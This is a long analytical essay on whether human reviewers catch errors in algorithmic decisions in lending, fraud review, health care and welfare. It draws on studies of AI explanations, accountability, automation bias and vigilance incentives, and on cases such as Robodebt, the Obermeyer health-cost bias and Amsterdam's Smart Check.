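Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues conducted an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 less expert volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

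The researchers have changed their account of the results while revising the paper. The first version, "The Narrative AI Advantage?" (2024), reported that screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The Harvard summary praised the written reasons as particularly effective because people followed them more. Following them more could have made decisions better or worse, depending on whether the rejected proposals were any good.

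The 2025 conference version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, retitled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than people working alone. Adding written reasons did not improve decisions further. It only made people follow the AI more, especially when it recommended rejection.

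The newest version is less favourable still. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not. People who read the reasons rejected substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. They were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

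The newer result should replace the 2025 claim that both AI groups beat unaided screening. Both versions found that written reasons made people follow the AI more without making their decisions better than the recommendation alone did, and for a bank or a hospital this matters more than the change between versions. However, the decisions were judged by the panel's opinion, and nobody yet knows which of the 48 projects would have improved anyone's health. An unusual proposal that the panel disliked might have been the best of them.

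The pattern of errors is worrying for anyone who screens people. Screeners can recheck a weak proposal they let through, but a good one they reject is out of the competition. A welfare officer who rejects a valid claim because the AI's reasons sound sensible may likewise never learn of her mistake unless the claimant appeals.

### Staff who overruled the model they understood

All of these explanations came from black-box models or were produced alongside them. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared a black box with a model people could follow at a real company, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, owner of the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

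Tapestry employs people called allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions in the experiment, they received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The allocators could understand how the formula worked, but not how the model did.

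The allocators accepted more of the black box's recommendations than the formula's. Where the two models were about equally good, the allocators overruled the formula more, so shops using it ran out of stock more often and sold less.

In interviews, the researchers learned that allocators made up stories to explain the formula's surprising recommendations. Suppose the formula recommends sending nine handbags to a shop. The allocator sees that last week's sales were low, decides that rain must have kept customers away, and sends fifteen. People reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complicated process better than they do, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting." The allocators had no basis for making up such stories about the black box, so they didn't change its recommendations.

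This seems the opposite of the apartment experiments, where people who saw the formula were less likely to correct an obvious mistake. But in both cases, people understood how the model worked and made worse decisions. An allocator can understand the formula and still not know how many handbags customers will want next week.

The Tapestry result has a second possible cause. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the black box. The researchers think this made the allocators more willing to accept its advice, and they attribute the result to both causes together. The finding comes from decisions that the allocators considered very uncertain, so it may not hold for routine ones.

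Rudin wants people to be able to overrule a model when they have information the model lacks, and the Tapestry study doesn't show that they shouldn't. A loan officer might overrule a model because she knows that an applicant spent ten years in a similar job, or because she assumes without evidence that the applicant had a difficult year. A bank could separate the two cases by asking officers to write down the fact that was missing from the file whenever they overrule the model.

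### The same fraud desk, tested twice

Even an experiment with real professionals can mislead if the task is too simple. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of an earlier experiment with analysts who check online purchases for fraud. A black-box model gives each purchase a risk score. The shop automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with very high ones, and the analysts review most of those in between. Both experiments tested whether analysts did better if they also saw feature attributions from LIME, SHAP or a third method.

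The earlier researchers had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, let analysts only accept or reject them, and counted how many answers were right. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%. They let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and measured how much money the shop lost through wrong decisions. They also showed some analysts random or irrelevant explanations to see whether real ones did better. They reached very different conclusions from the earlier study and found no evidence that any of the three methods helped.

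A made-up example shows why the fraud rate and the cost of mistakes matter so much. Suppose that without explanations, an analyst catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 20% of honest purchases. Explanations make her more suspicious, so she now catches 90% of frauds but blocks 28% of honest purchases. Each missed fraud costs the shop $400 and each blocked honest purchase costs it $50. For 1,000 purchases:

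| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes if 50% are fraudulent | 200 | 190 |
| Mistakes if 15% are fraudulent | 200 | 253 |
| Cost of mistakes if 15% are fraudulent | $20,500 | $17,900 |

The analyst behaves the same way in every row, but the explanations seem slightly helpful in the first, harmful in the second and helpful again in the third. A researcher who tested only the first row could not tell whether the shop should buy the software.

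Other studies don compare AI predictions with and without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a well-known experiment in which anaesthetists used an AI with SHAP explanations during surgery. It gave good evidence that the whole system could help them, but no group saw the predictions alone, so it could not show whether the explanations contributed.

The same caution applies to the medical experiments. Kayser and colleagues made the AI wrong 30% of the time, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study came from biased models. A good system gives wrong advice less often, so persuasive text would help more on average than it did in those studies. Doctors would also perhaps have less reason to look for mistakes, which would make the remaining ones harder to find.

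### From circuit boards to courtrooms

Expertise doesn't account for which of these explanations worked, since online workers benefited from the factory heatmaps almost as much as Siemens staff did, while hospital doctors with years of training followed a model that relied on bones. The clearest success came where the explanation pointed to something people could check for themselves in a few seconds. It also helped that the workers had been rejecting a lot of good advice, which left many mistakes to remove. Where people already followed the AI most of the time, they were more likely to drop their remaining good objections when given written reasons.

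In hospitals, the factory result applies best to scans with a small, visible abnormality, and less well to diagnoses that also depend on the patient's history and blood tests. The experiments were also much simpler than hospital work. The radiologists in Senoner's study spent about ten seconds on each x-ray, and none of the doctors could examine the patient or order another test.

Of these settings, fraud review is the most similar to lending. Fraud analysts and loan officers both work with tables of facts about a customer, get a risk score from a model and can phone the customer if something looks odd. In the best evidence from fraud review, feature attributions made no difference. A lender might do better to follow the factory's example and show loan officers something they can check, such as the bank statement behind each reported missed payment.

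None of these studies involved judges. A judge who sees that a defendant's age raised his risk score has nothing to compare him with, as an inspector can compare a circuit board with a faultless one. If she detains him, she never learns whether he would have been arrested again. These studies therefore give little reason to expect that explanations would help her spot wrong predictions. But the experiments didn't include the person being judged, and an explanation could still lead a defendant to point out that one of the offences isn't his.

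The experiments also gave people explanations whether or not they wanted them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants play lenders who received an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

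## Whether having to answer for a decision makes people more careful

The lenders in Chan's experiment might have looked at the explanations if they had expected to defend each refusal to a regulator. This kind of accountability puts pressure on the decision-maker, regardless of how well she understands the model. A loan officer has the same file and the same 31% risk score, but now someone may ask her why she refused the applicant.

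Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether having to answer for a decision makes people more careful, mostly by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of these experiments, said in an interview with Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better.

### When expecting questions improves thinking

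Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question themselves under these conditions:

- They learn that they will have to justify the decision before they form an opinion. A loan officer who finds out after refusing an applicant will look for ways to defend the refusal.
- They don't know what the audience thinks. If the officer knows that her manager wants fewer loans, she can please him by refusing.
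- The audience cares about accuracy, and not just about speed or keeping customers happy.
- The audience asks how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out.
- The audience knows enough to recognise a bad argument.
- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. People may resent questions that seem intrusive and put little effort into answering them.

The first two conditions matter because people have easier ways to cope with having to justify themselves than thinking harder. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, distinguish three responses. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Only people who don't know the audience's views and haven't committed themselves have a strong reason to imagine objections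 and test their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism".

Having to answer for a decision improves people's judgment under the right conditions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and took evidence against their own theories more seriously. But they also cite experiments in which accountable people stuck with failing decisions or paid more attention to weak evidence. For example, a loan officer who expects questions might give weight to an applicant's hobbies because ignoring part of the file could look careless. Hall (2015) adds that research has linked accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance reviews.

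Banks, courts and hospitals rarely meet all the conditions. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that most people at work know whom they answer to. Officers at a bank that has just paid for a model also have a strong hint about which answer the bank prefers.

### Judging the process or the outcome

A bank can hold its loan officers accountable in two ways. Under process accountability, it reviews how an officer checked the file and weighed the reasons, whether or not the borrower repaid. Under outcome accountability, it counts how many of her loans went bad, regardless of how she chose them.

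In most laboratory experiments, people do better when they are held accountable for how they decide (process accountability) than for the results (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe studies in which process accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and made them less likely to keep putting money into failing projects. One explanation is that people judged by results become anxious without learning how to do better.

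The benefit isn't universal, though. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no effect of process accountability in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. They also mention earlier evidence that people who have to justify their process use more information, both relevant and irrelevant.

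Patil and colleagues give two reasons why the laboratory results may not apply in real workplaces. Participants usually had to think for themselves because they didn't know which procedure the researchers considered good, whereas employees usually know which procedure is expected and can protect themselves by following it even when it is a bad one. The experiments may also have treated participants judged on their process with more respect, by inviting them to an interview about their thinking, while some groups judged on outcomes only got a bonus for right answers.

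Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues had 1,850 people spend ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Everyone had the same training, and the researchers randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, their process or both. The process score rewarded people for habits linked to accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and for writing reasons that other forecasters found useful.

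Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts and gave them a Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always completely certain and wrong. The outcome group scored 0.277, the group judged on both scored 0.297, and the process group scored 0.330. On a question with two possible answers, the gap between the outcome and process groups is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 63% chance and a 59% chance. But the process group was better at sharing knowledge, and its written reasons did more to improve other people's forecasts.

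In a separate comparison, people held accountable for their accuracy scored 0.282, while people not held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This difference is much larger, but Chang and colleagues warn that the groups weren't well matched. The second group also got no feedback, which could explain some of the gap.

Lenders would find it hard to judge loan officers by outcomes, as the outcome group was judged. The forecasters learned the right answer to every question within months, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An officer who answers only for defaults can therefore protect herself by refusing every doubtful applicant. A judge can protect himself in the same way by detaining people, since only a wrongful release can come to light.

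Tetlock and Mellers describe how easily people manipulate even ordinary business results. When managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. For decisions like lending and bail, some review of the process is hard to avoid, even though the forecasting experiment suggests that people forecast better when they answer for results.

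### Accountable people with automated aids

Few experiments have tested whether accountability makes people check a machine more carefully, and Wilkins found only two published ones in a 2019 review. In the better-known one, published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a system with an automated aid. They counted omission errors, where people missed a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, where people followed the aid even though other information contradicted it. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

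A loan officer makes an omission error if the model doesn't flag the wrongly recorded missed payment and she never looks at it. She makes a commission error if the applicant's bank statement shows that the payment arrived, but she follows the model's recommendation to refuse the loan.

The other experiment was Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Fifty-two students tried to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes unless they were accountable. This suggests that accountability can help people resist a bad aid, although the group of students was small.

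Telling professional pilots that they would be accountable, by contrast, made no significant difference when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students as well as commercial pilots. But naturally careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link doesn't show that a bank can make its staff careful by making them feel accountable.

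Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so an extra instruction from a researcher may add very little. The same could be true of judges and doctors. If so, the student experiments overstate what a new accountability rule would achieve in a court or hospital.

Adding a second person may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because people can learn from a warning to doubt a recommendation, but the warning doesn't tell them where to look when the machine reports nothing.

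### The decision that is easiest to defend

Accountability can also make people follow a machine more. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), an experiment with advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information their colleagues and clients would accept over more accurate information. When an organisation has officially adopted an AI, the AI's recommendation is often the most acceptable answer.

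Suppose a loan officer takes all the blame for a mistake if she overruled the model, but only a fifth of the blame if she followed it, because she can point to the recommendation. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. She can expect less blame for overruling it only if

(1 − p) × 1 < p × 0.2

which means that p has to be above 83%. An officer who simply wanted to be right would overrule the model whenever p was above 50%. Between those two figures, she follows a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong.

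Harsher penalties wouldn't solve this. If the bank doubles the blame for every mistake, the threshold stays at 83%, because both sides of the formula double. To bring it down to 50%, the bank has to treat an officer who follows bad advice as strictly as one who rejects good advice. Asking for a written reason only when officers disagree with the model pushes the threshold up, because disagreeing then takes more work as well as carrying more risk of blame.

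### Shifting responsibility to the AI

People may also stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested for this in an online experiment with 200 people, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP feature attributions. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

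On average, each person changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so consulting the AI left them slightly worse off. People who found the AI's reasoning clearer tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result. People who held it more responsible gave up right answers more often.

Matschak and colleagues offer fairly weak evidence for their conclusion that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so cause mistakes. They assigned explanations at random, but measured responsibility with a survey after the task. Letting the AI change their answers may therefore have led participants to hold it responsible, rather than the reverse. Seeing an explanation also had correlations of only about 0.1 with holding the AI responsible and with giving up right answers. In a group of 200, correlations that small could easily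 be due to chance.

The experiment also had low stakes and tested feelings of responsibility, not the effect of having to answer to someone. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and making them justify any switch to the AI's answer. The second would help correct the imbalance in blame because people would have to defend agreeing with the AI too. This study provides no experimental support for either suggestion.

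### Why better AI gets less attention

A person who feels fully responsible may still stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 CVs for a software engineering job. He randomly gave them either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, and told them what quality to expect.

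Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with the better AI worked faster and delegated more. A bank therefore can't predict how well its officers will decide with a new model by testing the model alone. The result doesn't mean that employers should buy worse software, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend it.

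According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, find that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI's work rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then decide to do without oversight, or to choose a less reliable AI, even when a careful person and a good AI would make the best decisions together.

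For example, suppose checking a recommendation takes $12 worth of the officer's effort and always reveals any mistake, and each mistake that gets through costs the bank $10,000. The bank can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus for each correct decision. She gets the bonus without checking whenever the model is right, so checking raises her chance of a bonus only by the model's error rate. To make checking worthwhile for her, the bonus has to be at least $12 divided by that rate.

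| Model's error rate | Bonus needed per application | Average loss prevented per application |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $60 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $240 | $500 |
| 1% | $1,200 | $100 |

In the last row, a $12 check would save the bank $100 on average, but the bank would have to pay the officer $1,200 per application to give her enough reason to do it. Pride in her work might lead her to check for less pay, and the example assumes that the bank learns about every mistake. Still, it shows why telling people to be vigilant works less well as models get better.

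### Overseers who take the blame

Critics say that laws requiring human oversight, such as the EU AI Act, often assign blame to someone who has little chance of catching the errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. A loan officer who signs 40 decisions a day can't spend 20 minutes checking each one, since that would take more than 13 hours. If she misses a mistake, the bank can say that a human approved the decision.

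The criticism holds for many systems, and research on accountability strengthens it. Having to answer for a decision can make someone look harder, but it doesn't give her the information to know whether an applicant will repay or whether a model treats asthma patients wrongly. If she can't detect the errors, making her answer for them mostly gives her a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

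Supporters of oversight can reply that these are faults in how organisations set up the job. An organisation can give people fewer cases and enough time for each. It can also let them overrule the system, which the Idaho officials who reviewed home-care cuts believed they could not do. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. But authority alone can make decisions worse, as it did at Tapestry, where allocators used it to overrule good advice. Authority works better when the overseer has something to check the advice against.

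Planting errors is a more promising way to keep reviewers attentive. Airport security already inserts images of fake weapons into x-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A bank could similarly put a wrong recommendation into one file in ten and pay the loan officer $120 for each one she catches. If she can't tell which files contain planted errors, she has to check them all. Her expected bonus is $12 per application, just enough to cover her effort. If the bank rewarded only good results, and the model had a 1% error rate, the bonus would have to be $1,200 instead of $120. Planted errors also give her feedback the same day, while defaults can take years to appear.

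The test works only if planted errors resemble real ones, and the bank has to remove them before they affect an applicant. It works best for errors in the data, such as a false record of a missed payment, which an officer could catch by checking the bank statement. The bank can't plant a type of mistake that nobody has thought of. If officers with enough time and authority still miss most of the planted errors, the bank can no longer claim that their approval protects applicants, and a regulator has good reason to question the bank instead of the officer who signed.

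## Errors that remain when everything about a system can be seen

To find the kinds of mistake that nobody has thought to plant, the bank could publish everything: the model, the data, the test results and the reasons for each refusal. Some errors would still remain, either because people could see them but not fix them, or because nobody thought to look for errors that would be easy to fix.

### Identical files, different futures

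Suppose a thousand loan applicants have exactly the same entries in their files, and 700 of them would repay. A rule that uses only the file has to treat them all alike. The bank makes 300 bad loans if it lends to all of them, and turns away 700 good borrowers if it refuses them all. The best possible rule is therefore wrong about 30% of these people, whether the bank uses a four-line scorecard or several hundred decision trees.

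Choosing at random leads to more mistakes. If the bank lent to 700 of them picked by lottery, it would make about 210 bad loans and turn away about 210 good borrowers, or 420 mistakes. In general, if a share p of people with the same record repay, the lowest possible error rate for that group is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

This error is irreducible only for a given set of facts. More information can reduce it, but only if it changes some decisions. Suppose the bank also asks about savings and finds that 95% of the 500 applicants with savings would repay, compared with 45% of the 500 without. By lending only to people with savings, it would make 250 mistakes instead of 300. But if the figures were 85% and 55%, the bank would still do best to lend to everyone, and would still make 300 mistakes.

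Openness lets people see how often this kind of error happens, but it doesn't help them correct a particular case in advance. The bank can publish the 30% figure, but it can't tell which 300 people will default, because their files and explanations are identical to everyone else's.

The public can still argue about which mistakes the bank should prefer. Suppose 300 of the thousand people would default and 700 would repay. If a bad loan costs the bank $5,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit, lending to everyone costs $1.5 million and refusing everyone costs $700,000. Refusing everyone is cheaper for the bank, even though it is the wrong decision for 70% of them. The public could see that choice in a published error rate, but not in an explanation of one refusal.

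### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find these patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its programme. Race was not an input to the software.

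Black patients were nonetheless sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because the developers had built the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated this as a measure of need. But the health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of doctors and barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care.

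The software predicted costs well, as it was designed to. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Greater accuracy would not have removed the bias. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $12,000 next year and the other $10,200. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy, whether or not it is a white-box model.

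To estimate the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The industry knew the goal was to predict costs. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten such products, including this one, by how well they did it. The goal also seemed reasonable, because one aim of the programme was to save money. An explanation of one patient's score would have listed diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, and few doctors would have objected to any of those.

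Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare the scores with separate evidence of health, such as blood pressure and laboratory tests. Doctors who decided whom to enrol also saw information from patients' records, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people at each score level.

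Once people knew about the error, they could correct most of it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the model's goal to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This repair required openness about the goal, but it also required someone who doubted the goal and had the health records to check it.

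### False and missing records

Openness helps most with a false entry about one person, like the stranger's missed payment or a typing error in a COMPAS form, as long as that person can see their own data. Missing facts are harder to notice, and noticing them may not be enough to fix the error. Suppose the woman has paid her rent on time for nine years, but the bank doesn't collect rent records. She can see that the published scorecard has no line for rent and complain, but the bank can't work out how many points to give her without rent records for thousands of past borrowers. Missing data can also hide a problem. Someone who can't afford to see a doctor may have no diagnoses on file, so a model that counts diagnoses would rate her as healthy.

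Wrongly recorded outcomes in the training data can distort the rule a model applies to everyone. Suppose a welfare office has investigated 1,000 local applicants and 1,000 foreign ones, and 100 people in each group made a serious mistake on their forms. The investigators found all of these mistakes, but also wrongly recorded one for 5% of the other locals and 15% of the other foreigners. The records now show 145 mistakes among locals and 235 among foreigners. A model trained on them will learn that foreign applicants are 62% more likely to make mistakes, although the true rates are the same.

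A readable model might reveal this pattern, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about foreigners. As with the asthma rule, testing the model on other records from the same source wouldn't expose the error. To find it, the office would need new investigators to recheck a sample of cases without knowing the original verdicts.

### When the world changes after training

A rule that was right when developers wrote it can also be wrong a year later. The bank's scorecard treats people who have been in their jobs for more than a year as safer borrowers. If the largest employer in town is about to close, hundreds of its staff will still look safe when they apply. The scorecard will seem as sensible as before to anyone who reads it, because the change happened in the local economy.

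Openness helps a little here. An analyst who hears about the closure can see that the scorecard relies on time in a job and warn the bank. If nobody makes that connection, the bank learns of the problem only when people miss payments. It can then correct the rule for new applicants, but it has already made the bad loans.

A change in the mix of cases can do as much damage as a change in people's circumstances. Suppose a model flags 70% of welfare applications that contain serious mistakes and 30% of those that don't. For every 1,000 applications:

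| | Half contain mistakes | 7% contain mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 15% |

The model is identical in both columns. Someone could read every line of it and still not know whether most of its flags will be right, because that also depends on who applies.

### Rules too long for anyone to read

Some errors remain in a fully visible rule because nobody checks every case it covers. A rule with twenty yes-or-no questions has just over a million possible combinations of answers. Checking one combination per second without stopping would take about twelve days, and with forty questions it would take about 35,000 years.

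Length matters much less when each answer adds the same number of points regardless of the other answers. A reader can then check forty lines one at a time in a few minutes. Errors are harder to find when the effect of one answer depends on the others, as it can in a flowchart like the twenty-page one in Arkansas. Each page may look reasonable even though one route through all twenty gives a disabled person too few hours of care.

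Publishing the rule lets people find such an error, and a developer can usually correct it once it is found. But everyone may assume that somebody else has already looked, as the history of the Heartbleed bug suggests. Developers can find more of these errors by writing down what should never happen, such as a new diagnosis reducing someone's hours of care, and having software search for combinations of answers that would cause it. This search catches only the faults that someone thought to rule out.

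### Robodebt: a one-line rule

A short rule can be wrong too. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government tried to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients with a scheme known as Robodebt. Its central method, income averaging, was to divide a person's income for the year by 26 and assume they earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefit for the other half. She earns nothing while on benefit and reports this truthfully. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives:

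| | What she earned each fortnight | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (made-up rates, for simplicity). She had no earnings, so she was entitled to the full A$600. The department assumes she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$200. It therefore decides that it overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

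Now suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight while he was on benefit, hid it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year. His yearly income is also A$26,000, so averaging gives him the same bill of A$5,200. He actually owes A$7,800, because he wasn't entitled to any benefit. The honest and dishonest claimants have the same yearly total, so dividing it more carefully would not distinguish them.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Many don't work standard full-time hours, and students' work follows an academic year that doesn't match the tax year.

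Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each on average. The Royal Commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Many people knew about the fault while the scheme was running. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, notes that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, although he told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). The government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

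Robodebt also continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal could overturn one person's debt while the department went on using the same method for everyone else. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describes the Royal Commission's criticism of the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman.

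The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, first expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable" method had become part of a government scheme. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she is startled by how many other ways the scheme failed the public, and she notes how little interest there had been in making sure it was legal. The minister had put the scheme forward as a budget measure to recover money, so the people who could have stopped it had a reason to keep it. Checking what each person had actually earned each fortnight would have corrected the error, but it would have taken much more work and brought in far less money.

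Critics had understood Robodebt's rule for about three years before the government gave it up. The error was visible and correctable, but nobody had both the power to correct it and a reason to. A supporter of transparency could reply that Robodebt wasn't an open system. The government produced more than 958,000 documents for the Royal Commission, and the public could have used some of them years earlier. That is a good argument for publishing the advice officials receive as well as the rules they apply.

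### Smart Check: an open model that failed its pilot

A national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 Dutch parents, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam's welfare department had a strong reason to avoid a similar scandal with its own model, Smart Check. The city began designing the model in 2019 and tried to do everything that experts on responsible AI recommend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

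Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could choose which applications to investigate, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more mistakes. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

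Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a white-box model of the same general kind as the additive model for pneumonia patients. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an employee in that department then checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city also gave staff training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

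The city consulted the consultancy Deloitte, its data protection officer and a university laboratory, among others. It also consulted the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts and drop age, but still opposed the model. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling every applicant to find them was disproportionate, but the city continued.

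### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on recent applications and had staff check the results without any consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives one set of figures for this original model:

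| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse in every row except the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake. These rates imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't make every measure equal, so reducing the gap on one tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of each group's applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

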